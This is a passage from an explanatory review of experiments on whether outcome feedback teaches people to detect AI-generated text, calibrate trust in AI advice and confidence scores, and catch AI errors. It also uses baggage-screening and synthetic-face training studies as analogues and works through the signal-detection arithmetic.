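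To match the texts closely, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o continue the first 500 words of a human text in the same style. They paired about 100 words of the continuation with about 100 words from the rest of the original. Repeating this across many genres produced 672 pairs, and each participant saw a random selection. One randomly chosen group learned after every pair which text GPT-4o had written, while the other saw its results only at the end.

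*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people with feedback were right 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%), compared with 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%) for people without it. In a choice between two items, *d′* is √2 times *z* of the proportion correct, provided people don't favour one side of the screen. The feedback group's *d′* was therefore about 0.55 and the other group's about 0.19. Feedback improved people's ability to tell the texts apart, but they remained fairly poor at it.

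The averages cover the whole session, including the first pair, when nobody had received any feedback. To measure improvement, the researchers estimated how the log-odds of a correct answer changed from one trial to the next. With feedback, the log-odds rose by 0.053 per trial (0.027 to 0.079), which multiplies the odds of being right by about 1.05. Without feedback, the estimated change was −0.012, not significantly different from zero. The researchers fitted a separate model to each group and did not test the difference between the slopes, but that difference is nearly four times its standard error.

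A slope in log-odds is easier to understand as a rise in accuracy. There are 16 steps from the first pair to the seventeenth, ignoring three extra pairs that checked attention, so the total rise is 16 × 0.053 = 0.85. Suppose accuracy was at the group's average of 65.1% halfway through:

log(0.651 / 0.349) = 0.62

Start: 0.62 − 0.42 = 0.20, or about 55% correct

End: 0.62 + 0.42 = 1.05, or about 74% correct

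That is a rise of 19 percentage points, or slightly more than one point per pair. The ends of the confidence interval give rises of about 10 and 28 points. The calculation is only illustrative, because the slope comes from a model that also adjusts for readability, confidence and other factors, and the group's actual accuracy rose and fell erratically. The feedback group had a consistent advantage only in the second half of the session.

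An improvement this fast conflicts less than it seems to with the lens model research, in which being told the right answer did little for people who had to weigh many imperfect cues. Here, people learned to rely less on one misleading cue, though they didn't stop using it. Participants tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, which was usually a mistake because they found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs. Without feedback, people's odds of being right were 7.9 times as high when they found the human text more readable as when they found the AI text more readable. With feedback, the ratio was 3.4.

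Feedback also seems to have weakened people's stereotypes about AI writing. Participants without feedback were right more often when the AI text was more static, formal and cohesive than the human one, which suggests that they expected AI to write that way. These features had no significant effect in the feedback group. A few people without feedback were wrong so consistently that they may well have been able to tell the texts apart but mistook the AI texts for the human ones. A few corrections could fix that, while learning a new and subtle sign of AI writing might take much longer.

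Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. Both groups were about equally confident on average, at 4.2 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Without feedback, people were less accurate the more confident they felt, and at the highest level of confidence they were right less than half the time. With feedback, accuracy at that level was far higher, but the link between confidence and accuracy over the whole scale was not statistically significant. Feedback clearly stopped confidence from being a sign of error, but it is unclear whether it made confidence a useful sign of being right.

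The result may not hold for every kind of text or feedback. Milička and colleagues note that Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman also gave immediate feedback on a detection task in an earlier study and found no improvement. The earlier paper includes few details about the feedback, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

Studies of AI-generated faces show why the paired design is useful. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, researchers randomly assigned 184 people to a short training session or no training. The trained group was 2.79 percentage points more accurate than the untrained group. It had become better at identifying synthetic faces but worse at identifying real ones, so at least part of the change was a greater readiness to call any face fake.

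In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, trained people also did better at choosing between a real and a synthetic face shown together, which a general suspicion of fakes can't explain. However, the training combined tips about visual flaws with feedback on each trial, so we don't know how much the feedback helped. The trained participants were also new recruits, so the comparison is weaker than one with random assignment.

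### Learning when to follow the system

In many jobs a person and an AI system judge the same item, and the person has to decide how much weight to give the system. An earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, separated this decision from the person's own ability. Eighty students acted as quality inspectors and used the length of vertical bars in pictures to decide whether each product was faulty. Half the products were faulty.

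An automatic alarm advised the students to reject each product or let it pass. The alarm was right 90% of the time (*d′* = 2.6) for half the students and 70% of the time (*d′* = 1.05) for the other half. The students working alone averaged a *d′* of about 1.79, so one alarm was clearly better than they were and the other was clearly worse. In each half, 20 students received feedback after every decision and 20 did not.

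| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone, *d′* | 1.78 | 1.79 |
| Student with the good alarm, *d′* | 2.48 | 2.00 |
| Student with the poor alarm, *d′* | 1.61 | 1.60 |

Feedback made no difference to students working alone, so it had not improved their ability to spot faulty products. Students using the good alarm improved greatly with feedback because they followed the alarm's advice more often. The *d′* of a person and a system together can therefore rise without either getting better at the task. Even with feedback, students using the good alarm did slightly worse than the alarm alone would have done.

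Feedback didn't stop students from relying too much on the poor alarm. They kept taking some of its advice, so they did worse than they had done alone, with or without feedback. Feedback made students follow the alarm more closely overall, and there was no sign in the analysis that this was limited to the good one. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an automatic aid as a teammate, so they give its advice some weight even when they would do better to ignore it.

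Every student, including those in the groups without feedback, had already practised with feedback on 60 products alone and then on 80 products with the alarm. So the experiment compared students who kept receiving feedback over the next 200 products with students who had stopped receiving it. The 80 practice trials with the good alarm were not enough to make students rely on it fully once the feedback ended. They may have needed more practice or regular reminders of how good the alarm was, but the results don't show which.

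A larger study, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021; final version 2024), compared feedback with explanations of the AI's predictions. In two experiments with 1,511 people in total, participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their estimate. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Some participants learned the true outcome after each revision, and some saw a chart of the factors behind the AI's predictions.

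The researchers measured reliance as the weight that each person gave to the AI's advice:

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − AI prediction)

Suppose someone first estimates 40% and the AI predicts 80%. Revising the estimate to 60% gives a weight of 0.5, and revising it to 80% gives a weight of 1. Moving past the AI's prediction to 90% gives 1.25, and moving away from it to 30% gives −0.25.

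Feedback increased the weight people gave the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The explanations had no consistent effect. But feedback improved accuracy only slightly. Errors fell by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by about 0.05 in the second, where the effect was not significant. The AI was better than most participants, so following it more should have helped them.

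Ahn and colleagues looked for the reason in analyses they had not planned. People overshot the AI's prediction in 21.3% of cases with feedback and 8.5% without feedback, and moved away from the prediction in 6.6% and 3.2% of cases, respectively. Some overshooting is reasonable, since a couple either wants a second date or doesn't, and moderate overshooting improved accuracy. Extreme overshooting and moving away from the AI's prediction both reduced the AI's benefit.

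People also reacted strongly to single failures. When they followed the AI's advice and it made their estimate worse, they gave the advice less weight on the next couple of estimates, and their errors tended to grow. A system that is right 79% of the time will fail about once in every five cases, so one failure is weak evidence about whether to follow it next time. The lens model research suggests the same weakness.

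In these experiments people learned how far to follow a system in general. To do better, they would need to learn which cases it gets wrong. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people can learn this, using an early AI model that answered questions about pictures. Participants saw a picture and a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly, without seeing its answer. They could succeed only by learning how the model tended to respond, such as answering "2" when a question began with "How many".

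People who received immediate feedback were about 13 percentage points more accurate than people who saw the same items without it. This suggests people can learn a system's weaknesses from about 50 examples. But the comparison involved just 28 people across two tasks, and the model's weaknesses were unusually regular. Showing people the model's confidence, or the parts of the picture it used, did not help them predict its behaviour.

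### Short sessions and artificial errors

Most of these experiments ended too early to show how far people could improve. Jones and colleagues gave feedback on four conversations before the final test, Milička and colleagues on 17 pairs of texts, and Ahn and colleagues on at most 12 couples. The Czech participants were still improving at the end. If that trend had continued, they would have been more than 99% accurate by the hundredth pair, which seems very unlikely for texts this closely matched. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have improved beyond 74%, or where they would have levelled off.

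The error rates also differed from those of most working systems. The chatbots were always wrong, wrong half the time or never wrong. Half of the simulated products were faulty, and half of the Czech texts came from an AI. If a system was wrong only 5% of the time, reviewers might learn much more slowly than these participants did, and at first they would mostly learn that the system is usually right. Students whose chatbot had always been right learned this too, which made the next error harder for them to catch.

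None of the experiments tested people again after a delay. The Czech participants received feedback until the last pair, so nobody knows how well they would have done a week later, or even on ten more pairs without feedback. The closest evidence comes from the quality inspectors, half of whom stopped receiving feedback within the same hour. In that half, those with the good alarm then used it less than students who still received feedback.

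Random assignment shows that feedback had an effect, but not how. Being told after each item whether an answer was right can make a dull task more engaging, and people may simply try harder. None of these studies tested this by including a third group that received encouragement or a running count of completed items, but no information about accuracy. Effort is a less likely explanation for the chatbot results, because feedback increased reliance on good chatbots and reduced it on bad ones. It is harder to rule out for the Czech texts, although people who were only trying harder would have had no obvious reason to rely less on readability.

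The participants were mostly students and people recruited online, and those who talked to the chatbot earned nothing extra for a correct answer. Professional reviewers know more and have more reason to be careful. They also rarely get such prompt and clear feedback at work. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people played games in which several AI advisers made recommendations at each decision, and the final score came only at the end of each game. A player with a poor score had to work out which decision had caused it and which adviser, if any, was to blame.

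## How accuracy changes from one graded item to the next

Some experiments give everyone feedback and track performance from one item to the next. Without a comparison group, they usually can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice, but they can show the shape of the learning curve and how much individuals differ.

The dots experiment by Li and Steyvers needs a comparison group less than most experiments do. Nothing on the screen except the feedback showed whether high confidence went with right or wrong answers, so people couldn't have learned how to read the confidence score from practice alone.

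### One confidence score, four meanings

Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each of their 200 participants to one of four versions of the AI. Every version was right half the time, but the versions showed different confidence levels for right and wrong answers. In the standard version, confidence was typically about 73% for right answers and 27% for wrong ones. These figures were about 88% and 50% in the overconfident version, and about 50% and 12% in the underconfident version. In the reversed version, confidence was typically 27% for right answers and 73% for wrong ones. Individual scores varied around these values, but someone who knew the pattern could still have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

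Li and Steyvers use "false alarm" for accepting a wrong answer. The table converts their figures into catch rates (how often people rejected wrong answers) and false-alarm rates (how often they rejected right ones), and computes *d′* from those group rates. The early false-alarm rate for the overconfident version is calculated from that group's accuracy.

| Version | Trials | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* |
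|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–10 | 62% | 52% | 28% | 0.6 |
| | 41–50 | 86% | 82% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Overconfident | 1–10 | 55% | 38% | 28% | 0.3 |
| | 41–50 | 87% | 81% | 8% | 2.3 |
| Underconfident | 1–10 | 62% | – | – | – |
| | 41–50 | 88% | – | – | – |
| Reversed | 1–10 | 42% | 32% | 49% | −0.4 |
| | 41–50 | 69% | 65% | 27% | 1.0 |

People with the overconfident version missed most of the wrong answers at first, because those answers often came with a score of 50% or more. By the end they did as well as people with the standard version. This matters because current AI systems, including language models, tend to be overconfident. People with the reversed version started with a negative *d′*, meaning they found right answers more suspicious than wrong ones. After forty trials, most of them had at least partly corrected this.

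The session took about nine minutes. The log-odds of a correct judgement rose by 0.049 to 0.064 per trial, depending on the version. This is close to the 0.053 that Milička and colleagues estimated for Czech readers with feedback, but the two tasks have little in common, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### What one item of feedback changes

The model that Li and Steyvers fitted to these judgements follows each participant's beliefs from trial to trial. On each trial *t*, the belief *v* that the answer is right is, in log-odds, baseline trust *b* plus *w* times the AI's stated confidence *q*. The feedback then gives the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is *δ* = *g* − *v*, so a confident belief that turns out to be mistaken produces a large error. The participant corrects both *b* and *w* in proportion to it:

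*b*ₜ₊₁ = *b*ₜ + *α* · *δ*ₜ

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + *β* · *δ*ₜ · log(*q*ₜ / (1 − *q*ₜ))

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain conditioning. The learning rates *α* and *β* each take one value after right AI answers and another after wrong ones. The logarithm in the second rule is zero at 50% confidence, so an item with that score can change a person's trust but not how they interpret confidence scores.

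Suppose a participant with the overconfident version starts from the average values, *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. The AI gives an answer with 60% confidence. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41, so the participant's belief is 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.41 = 0.88 in log-odds, or about 71%. The answer is wrong, which makes *δ* equal to −0.71. After wrong answers, the average learning rates for this version were 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for the weight:

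*b* = 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.71 = 0.27

*w* = 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.71 × 0.41 = 0.68

Before this item, the participant would on balance have believed any answer with more than 30% confidence; now that threshold is 40%. If the next answer comes with 90% confidence and is right, trust rises only to 0.32, but the weight rises to 0.85, because the learning rate for the weight after right answers was 0.55. The threshold hardly moves, but the participant's beliefs about answers with high and low confidence move further apart.

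With the underconfident version, the learning rates had the opposite pattern. Trust changed more after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14), and the weight changed more after wrong answers (0.49) than after right ones (0.04). Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that are most informative about the system. This describes the estimates fairly but doesn't explain how people do it. Participants couldn't have chosen suitable learning rates in advance, because they didn't yet know whether their AI was overconfident or underconfident.

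By trial 50, the average fitted weight had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in all versions except the reversed one. Combined with the average levels of trust, a weight of 2.8 puts the dividing line at about 48% for the standard version (the best place was 50%), 66% for the overconfident one (best 75%) and 29% for the underconfident one (best 25%). The fitted values suggest that people with the underconfident version improved from 62% to 88% accuracy with little change in their dividing line, which was nearly in the right place at both the start and the end.

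They changed in how closely their judgements followed the score. In the model, *v* is also the probability that the person accepts the answer, so someone with a low weight often goes against their own rule. A person with the average final values who always chose the likelier verdict would have been right at least 95% of the time with any of these three versions. Most of the remaining shortfall looks like inconsistency, which also limited people's accuracy in the lens model research. Part of the early inconsistency may come from averaging, though, because initial weights varied so much (a standard deviation of 1.8 around the mean of 0.69) that about a third of participants may have started out treating high confidence as a sign that the answer was wrong.

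### People who learn slowly or not at all

Averages are especially misleading for the reversed version. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who was at most 60% accurate over trials 31 to 50 as a non-learner. With the reversed version, 44% of participants were non-learners, compared with less than 15% for each of the other versions. If the non-learners were guessing, the rest must have averaged about 84% for the overall average to be 69%, and hardly anyone would have scored near that overall average.

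According to the model, learners and non-learners both began with a positive weight on the AI's confidence. By trial 50, the learners' average weight was −2.15, meaning they had learned to trust the AI less when its confidence was higher. The non-learners' average was 0.01. Learners adjusted the weight more than three times as fast as non-learners when the AI was right (0.14 vs. 0.04) and about thirty times as fast when it was wrong (0.50 vs. 0.015). Both groups adjusted their general trust at similar rates.

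Li and Steyvers describe the non-learners as resistant to changing their initial beliefs, but a weight of about zero is a change, since the average participant with this version started at 0.59. The non-learners seem to have stopped believing the score but not started using it in reverse. At the learning rates in the model, another 50 trials would have brought their weight to roughly −0.6 and their accuracy to about 64%, so some may have been learning slowly rather than unable to learn.

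The division into two groups is also rough, because it rests on 20 judgements per person. Someone who guessed every time would have a 13% chance of scoring above 60% and counting as a learner. The learning rates come from the same judgements used to sort people into groups, so they describe the difference between the groups but don't independently explain it.

A similar split appears in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, where 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify jagged curves. Each curve had one relevant stretch, either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B), surrounded by random peaks and valleys of similar size. A coloured overlay marked the part of the curve the AI was supposedly using. It covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant stretch, depending on the group. Everyone did 20 items with feedback, then 20 without.

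People averaged 69% on the items without feedback when the overlays were fully correct, and 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% with the less accurate overlays. Scores with correct overlays fell into two clusters, with 23 of the 51 people scoring 80% or more and many of the others staying near chance. With the two least accurate overlays, nobody scored above 75%. Worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who found the rule.

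These clusters affect how to interpret the finding that people rose above chance by the seventh training item. The researchers plotted cumulative accuracy averaged over the whole group. With 51 people and seven items each, an average of 55% or 56% would be enough to rule out chance. A few people who found the rule almost immediately could have produced that average while everyone else was still guessing. The curve shows when learning became detectable in the group, but not how many items a typical person needed.

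Some people who found a rule couldn't say what it was. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 correctly described the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to respond to a shape without putting it into words, or they may have found a different cue that worked. Asking overseers to name the mistake is a good way to check whether they understand it, but it can miss people who have learned to recognise the mistake and can't name it.

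Even general trust, the easiest thing to learn from feedback, barely changes in some people. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each worked with AI answers on ten grammar items, ten travel-planning items and ten questions about pictures. On every trial, participants decided whether to use the AI, learned whether it had been right and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating stayed the same in 67.3% of trials.

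People changed their ratings most often at the start of each task. They changed about 37% of ratings in each of the first three trials and between 29% and 33% in each later trial. Some decline is reasonable. For example, a person might start out believing that the AI is 70% accurate, as firmly as if they had already seen it get seven of ten answers right. By the rules of probability, an error on the first trial should lower their estimate to 7/11, or 64%. After six right answers and three wrong ones, the estimate would be 13/19, or 68%, and another error would lower it only to 65%, a change so small that the person might not bother to move the slider.

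That can't explain the people who never moved the slider in 30 trials, because their feedback was just as surprising as everyone else's. Their ratings differed from the AI's actual accuracy by an average of 29.5 percentage points at both the start and the end, while everyone else narrowed the gap from 30.5 points to 21.1. In a related analysis, knowledge of AI, enjoyment of hard thinking and general trust in automation did not predict whose ratings would stay flat throughout a task. Biswas and colleagues caution that people may have changed their beliefs without changing their ratings, since they may round their answers or lose interest in the slider.

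### Learning where a system fails

A confidence score is a single number on the screen, but overseers often have to work out for themselves which feature of an item goes with errors. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), an early study of how people do this, tested what makes an AI's error boundary easy or hard to learn. The error boundary is the line between inputs the system handles correctly and inputs it gets wrong.

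In the experiments, online workers inspected objects on a simulated production line with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers made the defects random, so workers couldn't become better inspectors and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

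Bansal and colleagues describe one worker's progress. The Marvin she worked with was always wrong about small circles and right about everything else. After an early loss, she began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its verdicts on small blue ones. After several more losses she learned to override those too, but then made another mistake on a red one. She then realised that colour was irrelevant and made no more mistakes. Most of her errors came before round 45. She followed a series of partial rules, keeping each until it failed, and a smooth curve of her score would hide those steps.

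Workers earned more when one combination of features, such as red and square, described all of Marvin's errors than when two separate combinations did. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible rules to consider. Irregular errors also made learning harder. When Marvin erred on 70% or 85% of the objects in its weak spot and never elsewhere, the share of workers who made the best choice rose steadily to 100%. When it erred on 85% of the objects in the weak spot and 15% of the others, the share stayed close to half.

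Marvin made errors on both sides of the boundary, so workers who expected a strict rule could have discarded the right one after a single exception. The payments may also have made some workers appear not to learn when they were just avoiding risk. Outside the weak spot, accepting Marvin's verdict earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, and roughly one acceptance in seven cost 16 cents. Even a worker who understood the pattern perfectly had almost nothing to gain from accepting.

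Each condition had 25 workers, but the results exclude those whose performance was in the bottom quarter. The researchers removed them to filter out people who weren't trying, but this probably also removed some who tried and failed. The 100% figure therefore applies to the more successful workers, and an employer who trained an entire team shouldn't expect it.

Popowski and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, also found that learning depended on the kind of rule. They asked people to predict the behaviour of algorithms, including one that ranked items by their number of likes. When an algorithm was "available, compact, and aligned", 61% of participants formed a largely or fully correct idea of how it worked. For other algorithms, such as one that ranked by the prevalence of commas, less than 1% did. People with a fully correct idea made 97.5%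 of their predictions correctly, so thinking of the rule was harder than applying it.

### A learning curve for real AI output

All these errors were artificial. Few studies have published item-by-item curves for people checking a real AI model's output, and there seem to be none for AI-written code or citations. One of the few is a small experiment by Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. It used English translations of spoken French made by Whisper, a speech system that OpenAI released in 2022.

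The 45 participants worked through 16 short passages. For each passage, they could play the French audio, read Whisper's translation and choose sentences for a professional to translate again. A separate AI model then used the final translation to answer a question. If it answered correctly, participants scored up to 12 points, minus some points for each sentence they had chosen. They lost 6 points if it answered incorrectly because of an error they had missed. Whisper had made such an error in 11 of the passages.

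This feedback is less informative than in most other experiments because the score covers a whole passage, not each sentence. Someone who chose two sentences out of four and scored points would know that at least one choice had probably been useful, but not which one. Even so, average scores rose over the session, and people became more selective about what they sent for retranslation.

How much people improved depended on how well they knew French. Those with intermediate French improved fastest, perhaps because the fluent speakers were already good at the start. People with basic French didn't improve. They marked more and more sentences as wrong as the session went on, apparently to avoid the penalty for a missed error. Feedback had made them more suspicious without helping them tell good translations from bad ones.

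However, the comparison between language groups is flawed because the groups differ partly in the ability that the experiment was measuring. Han and colleagues started from people's own ratings of their French, then moved some participants up or down according to how well they had judged the quality of other translations during the same session. For example, a self-described fluent speaker who judged badly could end up in the intermediate group. The groups are also small, with 13 to 18 people each, and the significance tests compare total scores rather than rates of improvement.

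People improved most on translations that were incomplete or unnatural, and on those with errors caused by unclear or similar-sounding speech. They handled errors in names and rare words relatively well from the start. They learned least about how topic affected accuracy, although Whisper did worse on sports than on science and participants knew that every passage would be about one or the other. People can notice an awkward sentence as they read it, but to notice that sports passages go wrong more often, they have to remember and compare the topics and results of earlier passages. The ranking is tentative because it is based on only 11 faulty passages across all these kinds of error.

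Some participants also saw highlights on the parts of a translation that another AI model had flagged as wrong. This group had the highest accuracy, at 70%, but the lowest average score, 38.5 points compared with 46.9 for people without any aid. They tended to send every highlighted sentence for retranslation, which raised their accuracy, but the unnecessary requests lowered their score.

### Where the curves level off

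Most of these experiments ended too early to show whether improvement had stopped. Han and colleagues' participants were still improving at the sixteenth passage, and the people who predicted how curves would be classified had only 20 graded items. Li and Steyvers continued for 50 trials, but they assumed steady improvement in log-odds, so the slope they report can't reveal a plateau. Their model suggests that people had more to learn. For the standard version, the weight that matches the AI's real accuracy at each level of confidence is 8, and the average participant had not reached 3.

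One group's accuracy did level off. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people judged a simulated AI's answers to 60 invented questions. They saw a confidence score with each answer and bet up to 10 cents on their own judgement before learning whether the answer was right. The group whose confidence scores were consistent throughout was 92% accurate both up to the fortieth question and after it.

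They stopped improving because they had nothing left to learn. The AI was right 70% of the time, with confidence spread evenly between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Between 45% and 55%, a score could belong to either kind of answer. The best policy was to accept everything above 45%, which fails only for wrong answers in the overlap:

0.30 × (0.55 − 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.20) = 0.086

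The highest accuracy anyone could expect was about 91%, and the participants' 92% differs from that only by chance. Higher confidence meant a better answer, which is the natural way to read the score, so most people needed little more than confirmation.

Other groups saw the same AI make a run of highly confident errors after the tenth question, and then return to normal. With nine such errors, people's accuracy was 72% up to the fortieth question and 84% afterwards. With five, it was 86% and then 90%, nearly as high as in the group that had seen none. People's bets recovered less. After the fortieth question, those who had seen five confident errors bet an average of 5.3 cents, against 6.8 cents for those who had seen none. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of the bet as a measure of trust in the AI. But people were betting on their own verdicts, so the smaller bets may equally show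 that they had lost confidence in their ability to judge the AI, even though that ability had mostly returned.

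## Whether the skill carries over to new kinds of error

Reviewers at work often meet errors unlike the ones they practised on. Suppose a reviewer checks AI-written summaries of drug trials, learns the right answer after each one and becomes good at catching wrong doses. That skill may later have to cross any of four gaps:

- **New items:** the reviewer meets wrong doses in summaries of other trials.
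- **A new error type:** a summary gives the right dose but leaves out a serious side effect.
- **A new task:** the reviewer moves to checking AI-written letters to patients.
- **A changed system:** the vendor replaces the model that writes the summaries, or the hospital buys a different product.

A new model will probably make new kinds of error, so people who switch models can face several changes at once. With each change, their general trust in the system and their ability to find its errors may carry over differently. People may extend their trust to work where it isn't justified, without being able to find the system's errors there.

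### New items

Most feedback experiments already test whether the skill carries over to new items, because people rarely judge the same item twice. The Czech readers who learned to spot AI texts, for example, saw a different pair on every trial. But these experiments don't show how much skill people lose when a familiar kind of error starts to look different.

Researchers have measured that loss in airport baggage screening. This is only an analogue of AI oversight, because screeners look for weapons in X-ray images, not for mistakes in a system's output. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had 16 young adults search images of cluttered bags for knives. In each of five sessions, participants searched 300 bags, 60 of which contained a knife, and received feedback after every response. The same four knives appeared throughout the first four sessions.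 In the fifth, the researchers switched to four knives that looked different and told participants to expect the change.

The catch rate rose from 71% in the first session to 80% in the fourth, then fell to 76% with the unfamiliar knives, so people kept about five of the nine percentage points they had gained. False alarms stayed at 4% to 5%. People kept more of their gain in speed: the average time to spot a knife fell from 1.87 seconds to 1.15, and rose only to 1.34 with the unfamiliar knives.

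Eye tracking showed that practice made people better at recognising a knife when they looked at it, but no more likely to look at it. They caught 77% of the knives they looked at in the first session, 89% in the fourth and 85% in the fifth. Every session used the same 89 bags as backgrounds, and the fifth had no untrained group for comparison, so some of what carried over may have been familiarity with the bags.

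### New types of error

There is no direct evidence on whether the skill carries over to new kinds of AI error, because the experiments with chatbots, confidence scores and speech translation did not train people on one type of error and then test them on another. The closest test was the first chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which students had four graded conversations on unrelated topics and then couldn't tell true answers from false ones on a fifth. Four conversations are too few to show what longer practice would do.

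The choice of training items made a large difference in a study of baggage screening, which is again an analogue. Gonzalez and Madhavan, in *Diversity during training enhances detection of novel stimuli*, trained students on 400 bags, half of which contained a dangerous object. One group searched for objects from a single category, such as guns. Another searched for guns, knives, scissors, glass objects and metal tools. Both groups learned after each bag whether they had been right. The next day, they and an untrained group searched 100 bags, without feedback, for objects outside all five categories. The *d′* values here are calculated from the group rates.

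| Training | Catch rate in training | Catch rate, new objects | False-alarm rate, new objects | *d′*, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 85% | 35% | 28% | 0.2 |
| Five categories | 72% | 69% | 11% | 1.7 |
| None | – | 30% | 20% | 0.3 |

People who had trained on one category were no better at finding new kinds of object than people with no training. Those who had trained on five categories found new kinds almost as well as the kinds they had trained on. During training, the one-category group caught more and responded faster, so an instructor who watched only those sessions would have preferred the one-category course.

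Gonzalez and Madhavan suggest that varied examples may help people form a broader idea of a dangerous object, make it likelier that a new object resembles one they remember, or help people pick objects out of clutter. The experiment was small and can't separate these explanations. The paper describes 36 participants, 12 in each group, but some of its statistics imply a larger number, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

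If the same holds for AI output, a reviewer who practises only on wrong doses may learn little that helps them notice omitted side effects. A reviewer who practises on several error types would appear to learn less during the course but might catch more errors afterwards.

Another approach is to teach people what normal items look like. Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, had 60 novices sort 196 X-ray images of single objects into categories, with feedback on each. A third of the novices sorted only dangerous objects, a third only safe ones and a third a mixture. Everyone then judged 168 whole bags, half of them dangerous. None of the dangerous objects in these bags had appeared in training, but their categories were familiar to everyone except those who had trained only on safe objects.

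The safe-object group was still better than the dangerous-object group at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, with an average *d′* of 1.46 against 1.00. The mixed group scored 1.45. Some everyday objects appeared in both the training and the test bags, but the safe-object group had a similar advantage on bags with few or no repeated objects.

The advantage came from fewer false alarms. The safe-object group wrongly flagged 15% of safe bags, compared with 38% for the dangerous-object group, but it also caught fewer threats (62% against 74%). Its members were more reluctant to flag bags, even though the researchers had told them to treat unfamiliar objects as dangerous. If they had flagged bags readily enough to produce 38% false alarms, with the same sensitivity, they would have caught about 88% of threats. The mixed group caught 70% of threats with 19% false alarms, which is probably the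 more useful result for an employer.

A later experiment by Muhl-Richardson and colleagues compared this kind of training with plain outcome feedback. Sixteen people spent two sessions judging whole bags and being told whether they were right. Another sixteen split the same total time between that task and identifying individual objects. The group that also identified objects had a *d′* of 1.62, compared with 1.37 for the other group, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

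### Cues that disappear

Training on AI-made faces is a closer analogue, because the images come from AI systems that keep changing. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* tested a five-minute course that pointed out flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, then gave feedback on ten practice faces. When participants of ordinary ability judged single faces, their average *d′*, where 0 is chance, was −0.49 without training and −0.07 with it. The untrained participants tended to judge fake faces more real than real ones. The trained participants didn't, but they were still guessing and missed about half of the fakes. Among "super-recognizers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, the average *d′* was 0.02 without training and 0.74 with it.

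The synthetic faces in both the course and the test came from one generator, StyleGAN3. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* used images from two kinds of generator but did not reserve either for the final test. Neither experiment can therefore show whether the skill would carry over to an unfamiliar generator. The two-generator paper predicts that its list of warning signs will need updating as the technology changes.

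Studies of morphed passport photos, which blend two people's faces, give a reason to doubt that the skill will carry over. The super-recognizer paper describes one study that left blurred hair and jawlines in the images, and training people to notice these flaws worked. Another study removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as unusually smooth skin, but the training had no effect. The researchers warn that training may help less as generators leave fewer visible flaws. Remembering a flaw for longer wouldn't help once generators stop producing it.

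The same can happen with AI text. Suppose a system leaves the citation out of 60% of its wrong summaries and 10% of its correct ones. A reviewer learns from feedback to flag every summary without a citation, which gives a *d′* of 1.53. In 100 summaries with 20 errors, the reviewer catches 12 errors and wrongly flags 8 correct summaries. The vendor then updates the system so that 10% of both wrong and correct summaries lack a citation. The reviewer, using the same rule, now catches only 2 of 20 errors, and *d′* is zero. Accuracy falls only from 84% to 74%, so a manager who tracks accuracy alone could miss most of the decline in error detection.

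A cue's meaning can even reverse. In the dots experiment, 44% of people shown the reversed confidence score failed to adapt within 50 trials.

A checking procedure is more likely to carry over than a cue that usually accompanies errors, because the procedure tests the claim itself. A reviewer who compares every dose in a summary with the original trial report will catch a wrong dose whichever model wrote the summary and whether or not it has a citation. But comparing doses won't reveal a missing side effect, and the reviewer needs a reliable source and enough time to read it.

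Outcome feedback may not lead people to learn such checking procedures. While a missing citation still predicts errors, people who just flag answers without one get many of the same "correct" messages for much less work. They may perform much like people who have learned to check, until the system changes. The baggage experiments are consistent with the idea that broader knowledge transfers better, but none directly compared learning a cue with learning a procedure.

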